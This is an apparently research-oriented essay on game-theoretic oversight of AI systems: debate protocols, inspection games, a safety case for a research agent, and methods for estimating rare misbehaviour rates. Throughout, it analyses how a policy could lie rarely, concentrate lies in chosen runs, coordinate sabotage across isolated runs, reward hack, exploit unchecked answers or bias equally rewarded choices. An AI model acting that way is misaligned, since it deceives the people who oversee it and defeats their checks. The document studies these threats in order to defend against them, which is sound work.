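| 1.5 | 0.088 | 0.00088 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.00016 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.00024 | 0.0000024 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 100,000 |

At ρ = 2, a policy that lies 1% of the time loses about a hundredth of what it lost in the game with a single judge. At ρ = 4, the loss is 64 times smaller than at ρ = 2.

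The calculation also shows that the theorem's bound is close to the best possible. If α is 0.0001, ρ is 2, and ε and η are ignored, the theorem limits the lying rate to 1.28%, while the policy just described could lie 0.64% of the time and stay within the allowed shortfall. The remaining factor of two arises because the estimator may also play up to α below its best, which can offset part of the prover's loss from lying.

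### What this asks of training

The last column of the table gives Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimate, up to a constant factor, of how many debates training needs before it gets a useful signal. In older recursive debate with random challenges, the number is of order q^d, where q is the number of subclaims per round and d is the number of rounds. With ten subclaims and five rounds, the opponent finds the flaw in about one debate in 100,000. The new protocol needs far fewer debates if ρ is well below q. For an argument in which all ten steps must hold, ρ is also 10 and the advantage disappears.

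The estimate is for a prover that lies often. If only one answer in a hundred is a lie, only one debate in a hundred can carry any signal about lying, so the number of debates presumably rises to about 3,200 at ρ = 2 and 100,000 at ρ = 4.

A developer who tried to detect the lies from the average payoff would need far more debates. Suppose payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is modest when the final round's payoff alone can be as high as 1. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.00016 would take about 400,000 debates. At ρ = 4, the developer would need about 1.7 billion. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't help, because the noise grows by the same factor.

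The estimator also has to be larger. The size required by the soundness proof grows with 1/η², and η has to be about as small as ε/ρ^(d+1). With five rounds, raising ρ from 2 to 4 multiplies the bound on the estimator's size by 4,096. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each split has to produce a small, fixed number of subclaims.

Training also has to find this estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody can run their construction in practice, because each adjustment uses the correct answers, which take exponential computing power to obtain. They prove that a good estimator of limited size exists, but ordinary training must find it another way. If training finds a worse estimator, the shortfall is larger and the limit on lying is looser. UK AISI suspects that the exponential construction is unavoidable in general and asks for natural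 assumptions under which a faster one would work. It also asks whether the prover could be less accurate, since the honest strategy has to recognize which of the estimator's probabilities is furthest from the truth.

Training also pushes less strongly against a lie as the lie gets rarer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a choice between one true and one false answer, the average push on the model's preference is proportional to p(1 − p)c, where p is the current probability of the lie. With c = 1.5, this is 0.375 when the model lies half the time and about 0.015 when it lies 1% of the time. Getting from 1% to 0.1% takes roughly ten times as many updates as getting from 10% to 1%. The push is as weak when the model lies 99% of the time on a question as when it lies 1% of the time, because the model rarely gives the true answer there.

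The one published attempt to train language models on the full protocol did not get far enough to test any of this. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had small open models debate multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. They updated the estimator at every iteration and the prover only at every fifth. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its policy barely changed.

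Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules, a prover can avoid negative payoffs by answering 0 every time, although Guan and Hou computed its reward somewhat differently. In a transcript from one of Guan and Hou's larger models, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator put nearly everything close to 50%. Guan and Hou do not regard the result as a refutation of the protocol. Their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about what much stronger models would do. It does show that small differences in reward can disappear in noise long before rare lies become the main concern.

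In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau hopes for training algorithms that come with evidence that no policy close to the equilibrium is exploration hacking, but says researchers are still far from such results. The table suggests how close to the equilibrium a policy must be to rule out rare lies as well.

### Requiring every policy to be nearly optimal

An approximate equilibrium limits only the average shortfall, so a player may put a little probability on a terrible strategy. A stricter notion, now called a well-supported approximate equilibrium, doesn't allow this. As Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis put it, every action that a player chooses with positive probability must be within a set distance of the best payoff available against the other player's strategy. *Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3* (2013) describes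 the notion as a repair of the more common one. According to *Computing Nash Equilibria*, it had a key role in the proof by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), who studied how hard it is for a computer to find an equilibrium in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*.

Suppose the permitted shortfall in the single-judge game is 0.02. The single-draw policy passes the ordinary test because its average shortfall over training runs is 0.015. It fails the stricter test because it has a positive probability of selecting the always-lying policy, whose shortfall is 1.5.

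A fixed policy that lies on 1% of questions passes both tests. It is a single strategy, played with probability 1, and its shortfall is 0.015. That shortfall is an average over questions within one strategy, so the average doesn't include any worse strategy.

A policy that flips a separate coin for each question does almost as well. Over a thousand equally likely questions, this is equivalent to picking a complete plan at random, usually one with around ten lies. A plan with 14 or more lies falls short by more than 0.02, so the stricter test excludes it. The policy picks such a plan about 13% of the time. If it never did, its lying rate would fall only from 1% to about 0.92%.

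The stricter notion excludes even the always-lying policy only if that policy's full cost exceeds the permitted shortfall α. In prover-estimator debate with five rounds and ρ = 2, that cost is at most about 0.016 plus the error term η. If α is 0.02 and η is small enough, a model that lied on every question would count as nearly optimal, and the stricter notion would accept it.

In principle, one can always convert an ordinary approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one by moving all the probability on strategies that do badly to better ones. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) shows that an ordinary equilibrium with shortfall α²/8 is precise enough to convert into a well-supported one at α. To get a well-supported equilibrium at 0.02, training would first have to reach an ordinary one with a shortfall of 0.00005. The conversion runs in reasonable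 time when a game's strategies fit in a table, but here each strategy is a whole language model. It would also leave the fixed policy unchanged, since that policy has no bad strategy to remove.

The test would exclude the fixed policy only if it applied to each question separately and required every answer to be nearly optimal for its question. A lie that earns 1.5 less than the best achievable reward on its question would then fail. But training measures an average, so lying on a question that makes up one thousandth of the data adds only 0.0015 to the average shortfall. To check the stricter condition, a developer would need to know the best achievable reward on each question, including those where nobody suspects a lie.

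## When checking is costly, rare lying can be exactly optimal

In the games so far, a policy that lies once in a hundred answers loses a little reward, so better training could in principle remove some of its lies. In those games, the opponent can check without using any resources. In practice, reading code and running tests take time and computing power. If the overseer weighs those resources against the harm of missing a lie, the exact equilibrium can contain lies, and better training won't remove them.

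### The inspection game

Game theorists call this an inspection game and first studied it for arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) works out how to spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) drops the assumption that one side's loss is the other's gain, since even a caught violation is bad for both. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

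A simpler version, with a price for each check and no limit on their number, is enough here. For each answer, the policy is honest or lies, and the overseer checks or doesn't, without seeing the other's choice. A check costs the overseer c and exposes any lie before it does harm. (In this section c is the price of a check, no longer the reward that a lie loses.) An unchecked lie costs the overseer H. The policy gains g from an unchecked lie and loses F if the overseer catches it. With c = 1, H = 100, g = 1 and F = 9, the payoffs are:

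| | Policy is honest | Policy lies |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | overseer −1, policy 0 | overseer −1, policy −9 |
| Overseer doesn't check | overseer 0, policy 0 | overseer −100, policy +1 |

No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. If the overseer always checks, the policy does best by being honest. The overseer can then save money by not checking, but that makes lying profitable, which gives the overseer a reason to check again.

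In equilibrium both players therefore randomize, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent:

1. Checking costs the overseer c per answer, and not checking costs it γH on average, where γ is the lying rate. The two are equal when γ = c/H, which is 1%.
2. If the overseer checks a share x of answers, a lie earns the policy (1 − x)g − xF on average, and an honest answer earns 0. The two are equal when x = g/(g + F), which is 10%.

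In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) gives the general formulas and shows that a game with this circular structure has only one equilibrium. The overseer loses an average of 1 per answer, with 0.1 from checking and 0.9 from missed lies.

The policy's shortfall is exactly zero. An honest policy would do just as well against this overseer, but the overseer would then do better to stop checking, and once it stopped, the policy would do better by lying.

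If the overseer can tell different kinds of question apart, the formula applies to each kind separately. The policy lies 0.01% of the time when the loss from a missed lie is 10,000, as it might be for password checks. If the loss is only 0.5, as for a log message, checking is never worthwhile and the policy always lies.

All this holds only if the policy gains from an unchecked lie. In the earlier game with two files, a flaw that the reviewer missed earned the same +1 as clean code, so the gain g was zero. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI oversight as an inspection game between a "solver" and an "auditor", and assumes that g is positive. It argues that training on human approval can favour a plausible wrong answer over an admission of uncertainty. A coder might likewise win approval by claiming that all its tests pass when it knows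 that one fails.

### Why a harsher penalty may not reduce lying

Raising the penalty F reduces checking but not lying. If the developer raises F from 9 to 99, the checking rate g/(g + F) falls from 10% to 1%, but the lying rate c/H stays at 1% because it doesn't depend on F. The share of answers that are undetected lies therefore rises from 0.9% to 0.99%.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved that in a game between drivers who may speed and police who may patrol, a higher fine eventually reduces patrols but not speeding. Drivers speed less at first, but the police then patrol less because there is less to catch, and speeding returns to its old rate. He calls the usual reasoning about deterrence the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it assumes that the probability of a patrol, like the weather, doesn't depend on what drivers do. Rewarding drivers for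 obeying the law has the same effect as raising the fine. In the AI example, a bonus of 0.5 for every honest answer would halve the checking rate to 5% and leave the lying rate at 1%.

In this model, only a change to the overseer's payoffs reduces lying. Halving the overseer's loss from each check halves the lying rate, as does adding 100 to its reward for each lie it catches. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor gains a reward for each catch, loses a fixed amount for each check, and incurs a further penalty if the answer turns out to be fine. With a reward of 100 per catch and a loss of 1 per check, the lying rate is 1% without the false-alarm penalty and about 2% with a penalty of 1. A developer who penalizes a critic for false alarms may therefore get more lies.

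Researchers dispute how far the result extends. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, finds it again in two richer models but acknowledges that other models of police and public lead to different conclusions. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent of each other.

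That objection matters for debate, where the coder's loss is usually the critic's gain. Suppose the critic cares only about its reward in the game, so that it gains F when it catches a lie, loses g when it misses one, and loses c for each check. The equilibrium lying rate is then c/(g + F). With c = g = 1, this is 10% when F = 9 and 1% when F = 99. A harsher penalty does reduce lying in this case, because it also raises the critic's reward for catching a lie.

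### Committing to check

Maschler's solution was to let the inspector announce its checking rate in advance and stick to it. The other side can't do the same, because it has promised to obey the rules and Maschler assumes it can't openly threaten to break them.

Suppose the overseer commits to checking 11% of answers. A lie then gives the policy an average payoff of 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 9 = −0.10, so its best strategy is never to lie. The overseer's total loss is 0.11 per answer, all from checking, compared with 1 without the commitment, even though it checks hardly more often. As the checking rate falls toward 10%, the loss approaches 0.1.

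Every check now finds an honest answer, so the overseer would like to skip checking. Von Stengel describes the inspector as deciding when to inspect with a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probability can be verified.

This is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the overseer as leader. In the theorem on prover-estimator debate, the prover leads instead, which does no harm because checking doesn't reduce the estimator's payoff. If the policy led in the inspection game, it could commit to lying just under 1% of the time. Checking would then lower the overseer's expected payoff, so the overseer would never check and every lie would get through.

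Commitment also makes penalties effective again. With F = 99, the overseer only has to check slightly more than 1% of answers, and with larger penalties it could check even fewer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds a related problem when a principal commits to random inspections and sets payments for the outcomes. The principal can always save by inspecting less and paying proportionally more for inspected outcomes, so no contract is optimal.

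In training, however, very rare checks with enormous penalties would teach the policy little. If it starts out lying 1% of the time and the overseer checks one answer in 10,000, the overseer catches only one lie per million answers.

A small margin above 10% has another weakness when training is only approximate. At 11%, each lie costs the policy just 0.10, so a policy that lies 1% of the time falls short by 0.001. If training leaves a shortfall of that size, the lies may remain despite the commitment. The table shows the highest lying rate that a shortfall of 0.001 allows, and what the overseer would then lose:

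| Share of answers checked | Cost of each lie to the policy | Highest lying rate | Overseer's loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.1 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.025% | 0.51 |

If the overseer commits to checking 11% of answers, it could still lose as much as it did without any commitment. Checking about a fifth of answers keeps its worst-case loss close to the lowest possible. Committing to too low a rate is far worse than committing to one that is too high. At 9%, the policy gains 0.10 on average from a lie, so its best response is to lie every time, and the overseer loses about 91 per answer.

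### Whether training is a commitment

In one respect, a training process is a very good way to commit to a checking rate. The developer writes a program that randomly picks answers to check, and the program keeps the same rate however honest the policy becomes. The developer doesn't have to announce the rate to the policy, because the policy's average reward already depends on how often the overseer catches its lies.

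Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that works much like this. An auditor model flags suspicious answers, which all go to a more expensive judge, such as a person or a debate. The judge also reviews a fixed random share of the unflagged answers. The random draw comes after the answer and the flag are final, and neither the answering model nor the auditor sees it, so the auditor can't hide errors by never flagging anything. If the random review exposes an error, the developer can penalize both models.

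But such a commitment covers only the answers that the program samples. If people later use the coder's answers without checks, nothing deters a policy from lying when it can tell that it won't be checked. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, raises the question of how a debate would change if an AI system knew that it was in training and wanted to avoid modification. It also notes that training can change what an AI system values, whereas most economic models hold this fixed. In an inspection game, a penalty changes the payoff from lying but not the policy's interest in lying, while training might change both. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) relies on the agent's interests instead of deterrence. Its agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and safety depends on the agent voluntarily deferring to a person.

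The commitment also fails if a learned critic decides when to check and loses some reward for each check. As the policy becomes more honest, training teaches the critic to check less. Tsebelis argues that players who simply repeat whatever paid better last time will still reach the mixed equilibrium. But Agarwal and colleagues find that players who adjust gradually generally don't converge to it, and they recommend changing the rewards during training to keep the solver honest without constant audits.

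One experiment tested this with a 7-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen family. The solver either wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor could object by writing one test that it expected the program to fail. A controller chose among eight reward schemes during training. The share of attempts in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% under two fixed schemes. However, each result comes from a single training run, and on a separate benchmark the solver abstained so often that it solved fewer problems than under one of the fixed schemes. Much of the wrong code was presumably due to lack of ability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that lie only once in a hundred answers.

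### A critic that meets few lies

A program can set how often the critic checks answers, but not how accurately it judges them. If the critic checks 11% of answers, it must catch more than 91% of the lies it examines to deter lying. False alarms raise this required catch rate. In a version of the model with an unreliable judge, Agarwal and colleagues find that the required checking rate is inversely proportional to the gap between the rates at which the judge condemns lies and honest answers. A judge that condemns 80% of lies and 10% of honest answers would have to examine over 14% of answers, compared with 10% for a perfect judge.

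A learned critic might fall below such a threshold because the commitment works. In the mixed equilibrium, the critic checks 10% of answers and 1% of all answers are lies, so it catches one lie per thousand answers. Once the policy stops lying, the critic catches none, and the cycle that Irving and colleagues anticipated in debate could begin even though the checking rate is the same. This is still a conjecture. Agarwal and colleagues show that a critic can lose its incentive to check, which is different from losing the ability.

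Honest mistakes might keep the critic in practice, although finding accidental bugs may not prepare it for flaws that a coder has deliberately hidden. Honest mistakes also change the equilibrium. In the version with an unreliable judge, an auditor that is rewarded enough for each catch will check every answer even if the solver always tries to be honest, because there are still errors to find. With a perfect judge and the numbers used here, checking every answer becomes worthwhile for the overseer once honest mistakes exceed 1% of answers, and the solver then never gains by lying. The mixed equilibrium with rare lies is therefore a problem mainly for systems that seldom make mistakes.

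Developers could also plant known lies among the answers, or keep older, less honest versions of the policy as opponents. Either would give the critic regular practice, but only on kinds of lies that someone has already thought of or an earlier policy has already told. The theory offers little guidance on how much checking would make up for the lack of practice on other kinds. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies for several settings but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

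## How much harm rare lies can do and how many samples reveal them

If some rare lies survive both training and checking, a developer can still use the system where a few lies do little damage. The safety case sketch that Buhl and colleagues published in May 2025 rests on this idea. It argues that an AI agent could safely do research inside an AI company, and it makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent to an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
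2. In any such equilibrium, the agent's lying rate is low.
3. The lying rate stays below a set limit during deployment.
4. At that rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 2 needs a proof like the theorem on prover-estimator debate. Claims 3 and 4 concern what happens once people use the agent.

The agent works in the isolated datacentre mentioned earlier. Developers send it a question that would take a person 5 to 15 days, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, and get back something like a research paper.

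After the agent's initial training, the developer uses debates to assess every action it takes, for instance on whether it was the right next step, and retrains it on the results every k steps. A policy that starts lying at this stage therefore still loses reward for the lies that debates expose. But a verdict only changes the weights at the next update, which doesn't undo what the agent has done in the meantime.

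### The regret bound

In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Christiano (2021) defined a setting in which this delay matters little, to study how to find a good training objective separately from how to make a model pursue it robustly.

Let L be the most that a single decision can lose, and k the number of decisions between updates. The stakes are low if Lk is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is then at most of order Lk√T. If training leaves a lying rate of γ, the bound that Buhl and colleagues give is of order

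Lk√T + LγT.

The first term is the harm from learning late, and the second is the harm from lies that training never removes. As T grows, the first term shrinks per decision, while the second stays at Lγ per decision. With k = 10 and γ = 1%, and ignoring constant factors, both terms come to 10,000 L after a million decisions. After 100 million decisions, the first is 100,000 L and the second is a million L.

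Whether a 1% lying rate is acceptable depends on L, the loss from the worst possible decision. If that decision wastes an hour of computing time, the remaining lies waste at most 36 seconds per decision on average. But a 1% rate is not reassuring if a single decision could release the agent's weights to the outside world.

Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems probably won't be in a low-stakes setting. One of their ideas for high-stakes settings is to debate many candidate actions before the agent carries out any of them. They expect this to reduce the loss but not to complete the argument.

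### How many lies sabotage takes

The agent could cause harm by sabotaging research, hiding malicious code in its output, or escaping from the datacentre. The sketch develops the argument only for sabotage. It assumes that effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, such as faking data, running a misleading experiment or putting a false claim in the paper, and argues that the agent's limited lying rate prevents it from completing Z of them in one run.

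Nobody has estimated Z for a real deployment, and Buhl and colleagues leave that to future threat modelling. They note that Z could fall if continued training makes the agent more capable. Otherwise they are deliberately pessimistic, treating every error as the most harmful one available, as if the agent were scheming with perfect skill. The real situation may be better, since they also think it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

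Suppose that a run consists of 100 actions and γ is 1%, so that the agent tells one lie per run on average. If the lies are independent, the number of lies in a run follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly j lies is

C(100, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(100 − j),

where C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j actions out of 100. Adding up the terms gives five or more lies in 0.34% of runs, and ten or more in about one run in 13 million. If sabotage takes ten bad actions, this looks very safe.

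The result depends almost entirely on independence. Each policy in the table lies in 1% of its actions on average:

| How the lies fall | Five or more in a run | Ten or more in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 1% on each action | 0.34% | 0.000008% |
| Training has a 1% chance of producing a policy that always lies | 1% | 1% |
| One run in 20 has a lying rate of 20%, the others none | 5% | 5% |
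| The policy lies just often enough in chosen runs | 20% | 10% |

Ten lies are about 130,000 times more likely under the always-lying policy than under a policy that lies independently in each run, although a developer would soon notice the always-lying policy. The policy in the third row is harder to notice. It might lie only in runs about one topic, such as how to monitor AI systems.

The last row shows the worst case. Over n actions, a policy tells nγ lies on average, so it can tell Z or more lies in at most a fraction nγ/Z of runs. This is Markov's inequality, and a limit on the average lying rate alone can't guarantee a tighter bound. Reducing the worst case for ten lies to one run in a million would require a lying rate of one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues call this step of their argument straightforward, and propose to support it by calculating the expected number of bad actions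 from a probability distribution over the error rate. That calculation is enough only if there is some further reason to think that the agent doesn't concentrate its lies in particular runs.

The length of a run matters too. A 12-hour run might well contain 1,000 actions instead of 100. At a lying rate of 1%, the agent would then tell ten or more lies in about 54% of runs, even if the lies were independent. The rate would have to fall to 0.1% to make ten or more lies about as unlikely as in a 100-action run at 1%.

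### Keeping runs apart

The calculation counts only lies within a single run. Two 12-hour runs a day make 730 a year. With 100 actions per run and independent lies, the chance that at least one run in the year contains ten or more lies is about one in 18,000. But if lies from different runs can add up to one act of sabotage, the agent reaches its tenth lie after ten runs on average, or five days.

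Buhl and colleagues say that their argument works only if runs are isolated. They suggest resetting the datacentre between runs and looking for suspicious correlations between outputs over longer periods. They concede that an agent might interfere with the reset, and that runs might coordinate even if the reset works.

For example, ten papers could each contain one false result that exaggerates how well the same monitoring method works. No information has to pass between runs for this to happen, because a tendency in the model's weights is enough. A developer who read all ten might mistake the results for independent confirmations.

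### When repeated checks are independent

The final paper has to pass n debates on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. The developer trains a "checker" version of the model to hold these debates.

Let m be the chance that a particular false paper passes one debate. If the debates on that paper are independent given its content, it passes all n debates with probability m^n. The share of false papers that pass all n debates is the average of m^n over false papers, which can be much larger than the nth power of the average m.

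In the earlier example, m was 10% for every false paper, and three debates let through 0.1% of them. Now suppose that 1% of false papers always pass and the others pass about 9% of the time. The average pass rate for a single debate is still 10%, but three debates let through 1.07% and ten debates let through 1%, and adding more debates can't bring the share below 1%.

Fresh random samples vary the path each debate takes, but they don't change the weights the checker shares with the agent or any misconception the human judges share. Buhl and colleagues similarly distinguish judges' random errors, which should average out over training, from their systematic errors, which remain. Using different judges and separately trained checkers would make the debates more independent, but it would cost more.

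A developer can test for dependence between debates on the same paper by planting false papers and holding two debates on each. If the debates are independent and the pass rate is 10%, about 10 planted papers in 1,000 would pass both. In the mixed example, about 18 would. The test covers only the kinds of falsehood that someone thought to plant.

Requiring a paper to pass every debate also rejects more true papers. If each debate wrongly rejects a true paper 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, a ten-debate requirement rejects 40% of true papers.

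### How many answers to check

Claims 2 and 3 both put a number on the lying rate, and a developer can test that number by checking a sample of answers. If the lying rate is γ, the chance of seeing at least one lie among n randomly chosen answers is 1 − (1 − γ)^n. This reaches 95% when n is about 3/γ, which is about 3,000 answers at a lying rate of 0.1%. A developer who checks 3,000 randomly chosen answers and finds no lie can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

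This assumes that the judge recognizes every lie it sees. If it recognizes only a share r of them, the sample measures rγ instead of γ:

| Lying rate | Answers to check, judge recognizes every lie | Answers to check, judge recognizes one lie in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| One in ten million | 30 million | 300 million |

The last row shows the rate required by the worst-case calculation for ten lies. If the judge recognizes none of the lies, no sample is large enough to reveal them.

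Training with debates discourages the lies that debates expose, so the lies that remain are disproportionately ones that debates miss. A developer who uses debates to judge the sample could therefore miss them too. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, a list of open research problems, describes a deliberate version of this problem, in which AI systems act harmfully only in the very rare cases where human supervision will predictably fail.

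False alarms add to the work. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of honest answers and the lying rate is 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 answers produces about 30 false alarms and 3 lies that someone then has to tell apart.

The sample should also consist of different questions, because asking one question 3,000 times won't detect a policy that lies only on certain other questions.

### Estimating the rate of lies too rare to sample

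Several research groups have tried to estimate the rate of a rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies models that always give the same output for the same input, so the only randomness is in the choice of input. Such models correspond to the policy with a fixed set of questions.

The researchers used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and fed them random strings such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token as its next output. For each model and type of string, they selected 256 tokens whose true probabilities, measured on 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few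 for most of these tokens to appear even once under ordinary sampling.

Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an event has a probability of one in 100,000 but happens 10% of the time under the altered distribution. In the simplest case, each occurrence then has a weight of 1/10,000. A thousand samples contain about 100 occurrences, so the weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by a thousand gives back one in 100,000.

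Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, which Wu and Hilton point out can be impossible. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse to find an input that gives a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A policy that lies on a fixed set of questions could present the same difficulty if the set looks arbitrary.

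They therefore also tested methods that don't search for a trigger. One records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. A thousand records yield a million combinations, and the estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target token. This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

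That ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's output with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without the correction, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens on the same benchmark. Parulekar and Liu propose breaking a rare event into a chain of more common steps, so that three steps with a probability of one in a hundred each give a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than recombining activations on two of the three models and about as accurate on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombining activations scored better because it tends to overestimate, which is the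 more useful error for a developer who mainly fears missing a danger.

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same question can get an honest answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models that developers had trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% had produced at least one. These were failures to refuse, not lies, but they show that checking one answer per question can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce a harmful answer.

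Angell and colleagues avoided drawing 10,000 samples each time by altering the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then applying the importance-sampling correction. They matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

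Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of rarer events by training the altered model's weights. They tested models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. On the smaller model, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Once the altered model was trained, each estimate took 128 samples. For events defined by whether a certain token appeared, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is counted.

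A factor of 16 is good for an event that rare, but the probability of a lie is harder to estimate than that of a token. All these methods can replace millions of samples, but they still need a rule that recognizes the behaviour when it occurs. When applied to sampled answers, importance sampling can also fail if the altered model tells different lies from the original. The estimate may then omit the original's lies entirely and come out far too low, and the samples would not reveal the error.

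### Extrapolating to a larger deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to estimate how likely the worst question in a much larger deployment is to trigger a given behaviour. For each test question, they compute the probability that the model shows the behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. When the behaviour is one specific output, they can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a scale where theory predicts a straight line, and extend it to the larger deployment.

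Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one in 10⁸ probability of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ probability. Asking ten times as many questions has halved the exponent. On the fitted line, it halves again with each further tenfold increase, so the probability should be 1% for the worst of 10,000 questions and 10% for the worst of 100,000. A behaviour that testers never saw could therefore occur regularly on at least one question.

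Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also gave a Claude model 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, while forecasts from a simpler curve were off by 0.12.

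The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, and they assumed that the questions came from the same source in both. The method also works only if the risk rises gradually from one question to the next. If a policy lied with near certainty on one rare kind of question and almost never on any other, the slope of the ten highest test values would not predict the lies.

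### Rates measured in real use

OpenAI has compared pre-release forecasts of model behaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases in the GPT-5 series, using an automated grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about tool use.

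The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the grader found 35.2. At those rates, 100 million replies would contain 35,200 cases rather than the forecast 1,700.

This error arose mainly because the simulated environment, including the model's tools, didn't match the real one, so a larger sample would not have fixed it. With a perfect match, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The model appeared to suspect a test about as rarely in the simulation as in real use, which eases the concern about a policy that behaves well only when it expects a check.

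Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, so any lie the grader cannot recognize is missing from both the forecast and the measured rate. These two figures can therefore agree closely even when both are wrong.

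## Choosing among equally rewarded answers with a hidden bias

Better estimates of the lying rate do not help against a policy that never lies. A coder that submits only correct programs can still choose among correct programs to suit a side goal. In *Unexploitable search*, posted two weeks after the safety case sketch, Pfau and Irving argue that this leaves a gap in guarantees for low-stakes settings. If many answers earn the same reward, a misaligned system can choose the ones that suit its goal in task after task, and the small effects can add up.

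Suppose a team asks a coder for an upload function, a logging function and a password reset in three separate requests. Several libraries would work for each, and the coder picks the same obscure one every time. A flaw in that library would open all three functions to attack. Research advice also leaves room for a hidden bias in the choice of answer, as in the earlier example of a system that never mentions what the researchers have overlooked.

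### A secret reward and a covert channel

Pfau and Irving formalize the problem as follows. Let x be a task drawn from a distribution μ, y an answer, and R(x, y) the visible reward, between 0 and 1. An agent A gives the answer A(x) to task x, so its average reward is

E[R(x, A(x))], with x drawn from μ.

Finding the best possible answer to every task is usually infeasible. The yardstick is therefore an agent A\* with a near-optimal average reward, and the agent under study has to come within some small ε of it:

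E[R(x, A(x))] ≥ E[R(x, A\*(x))] − ε.

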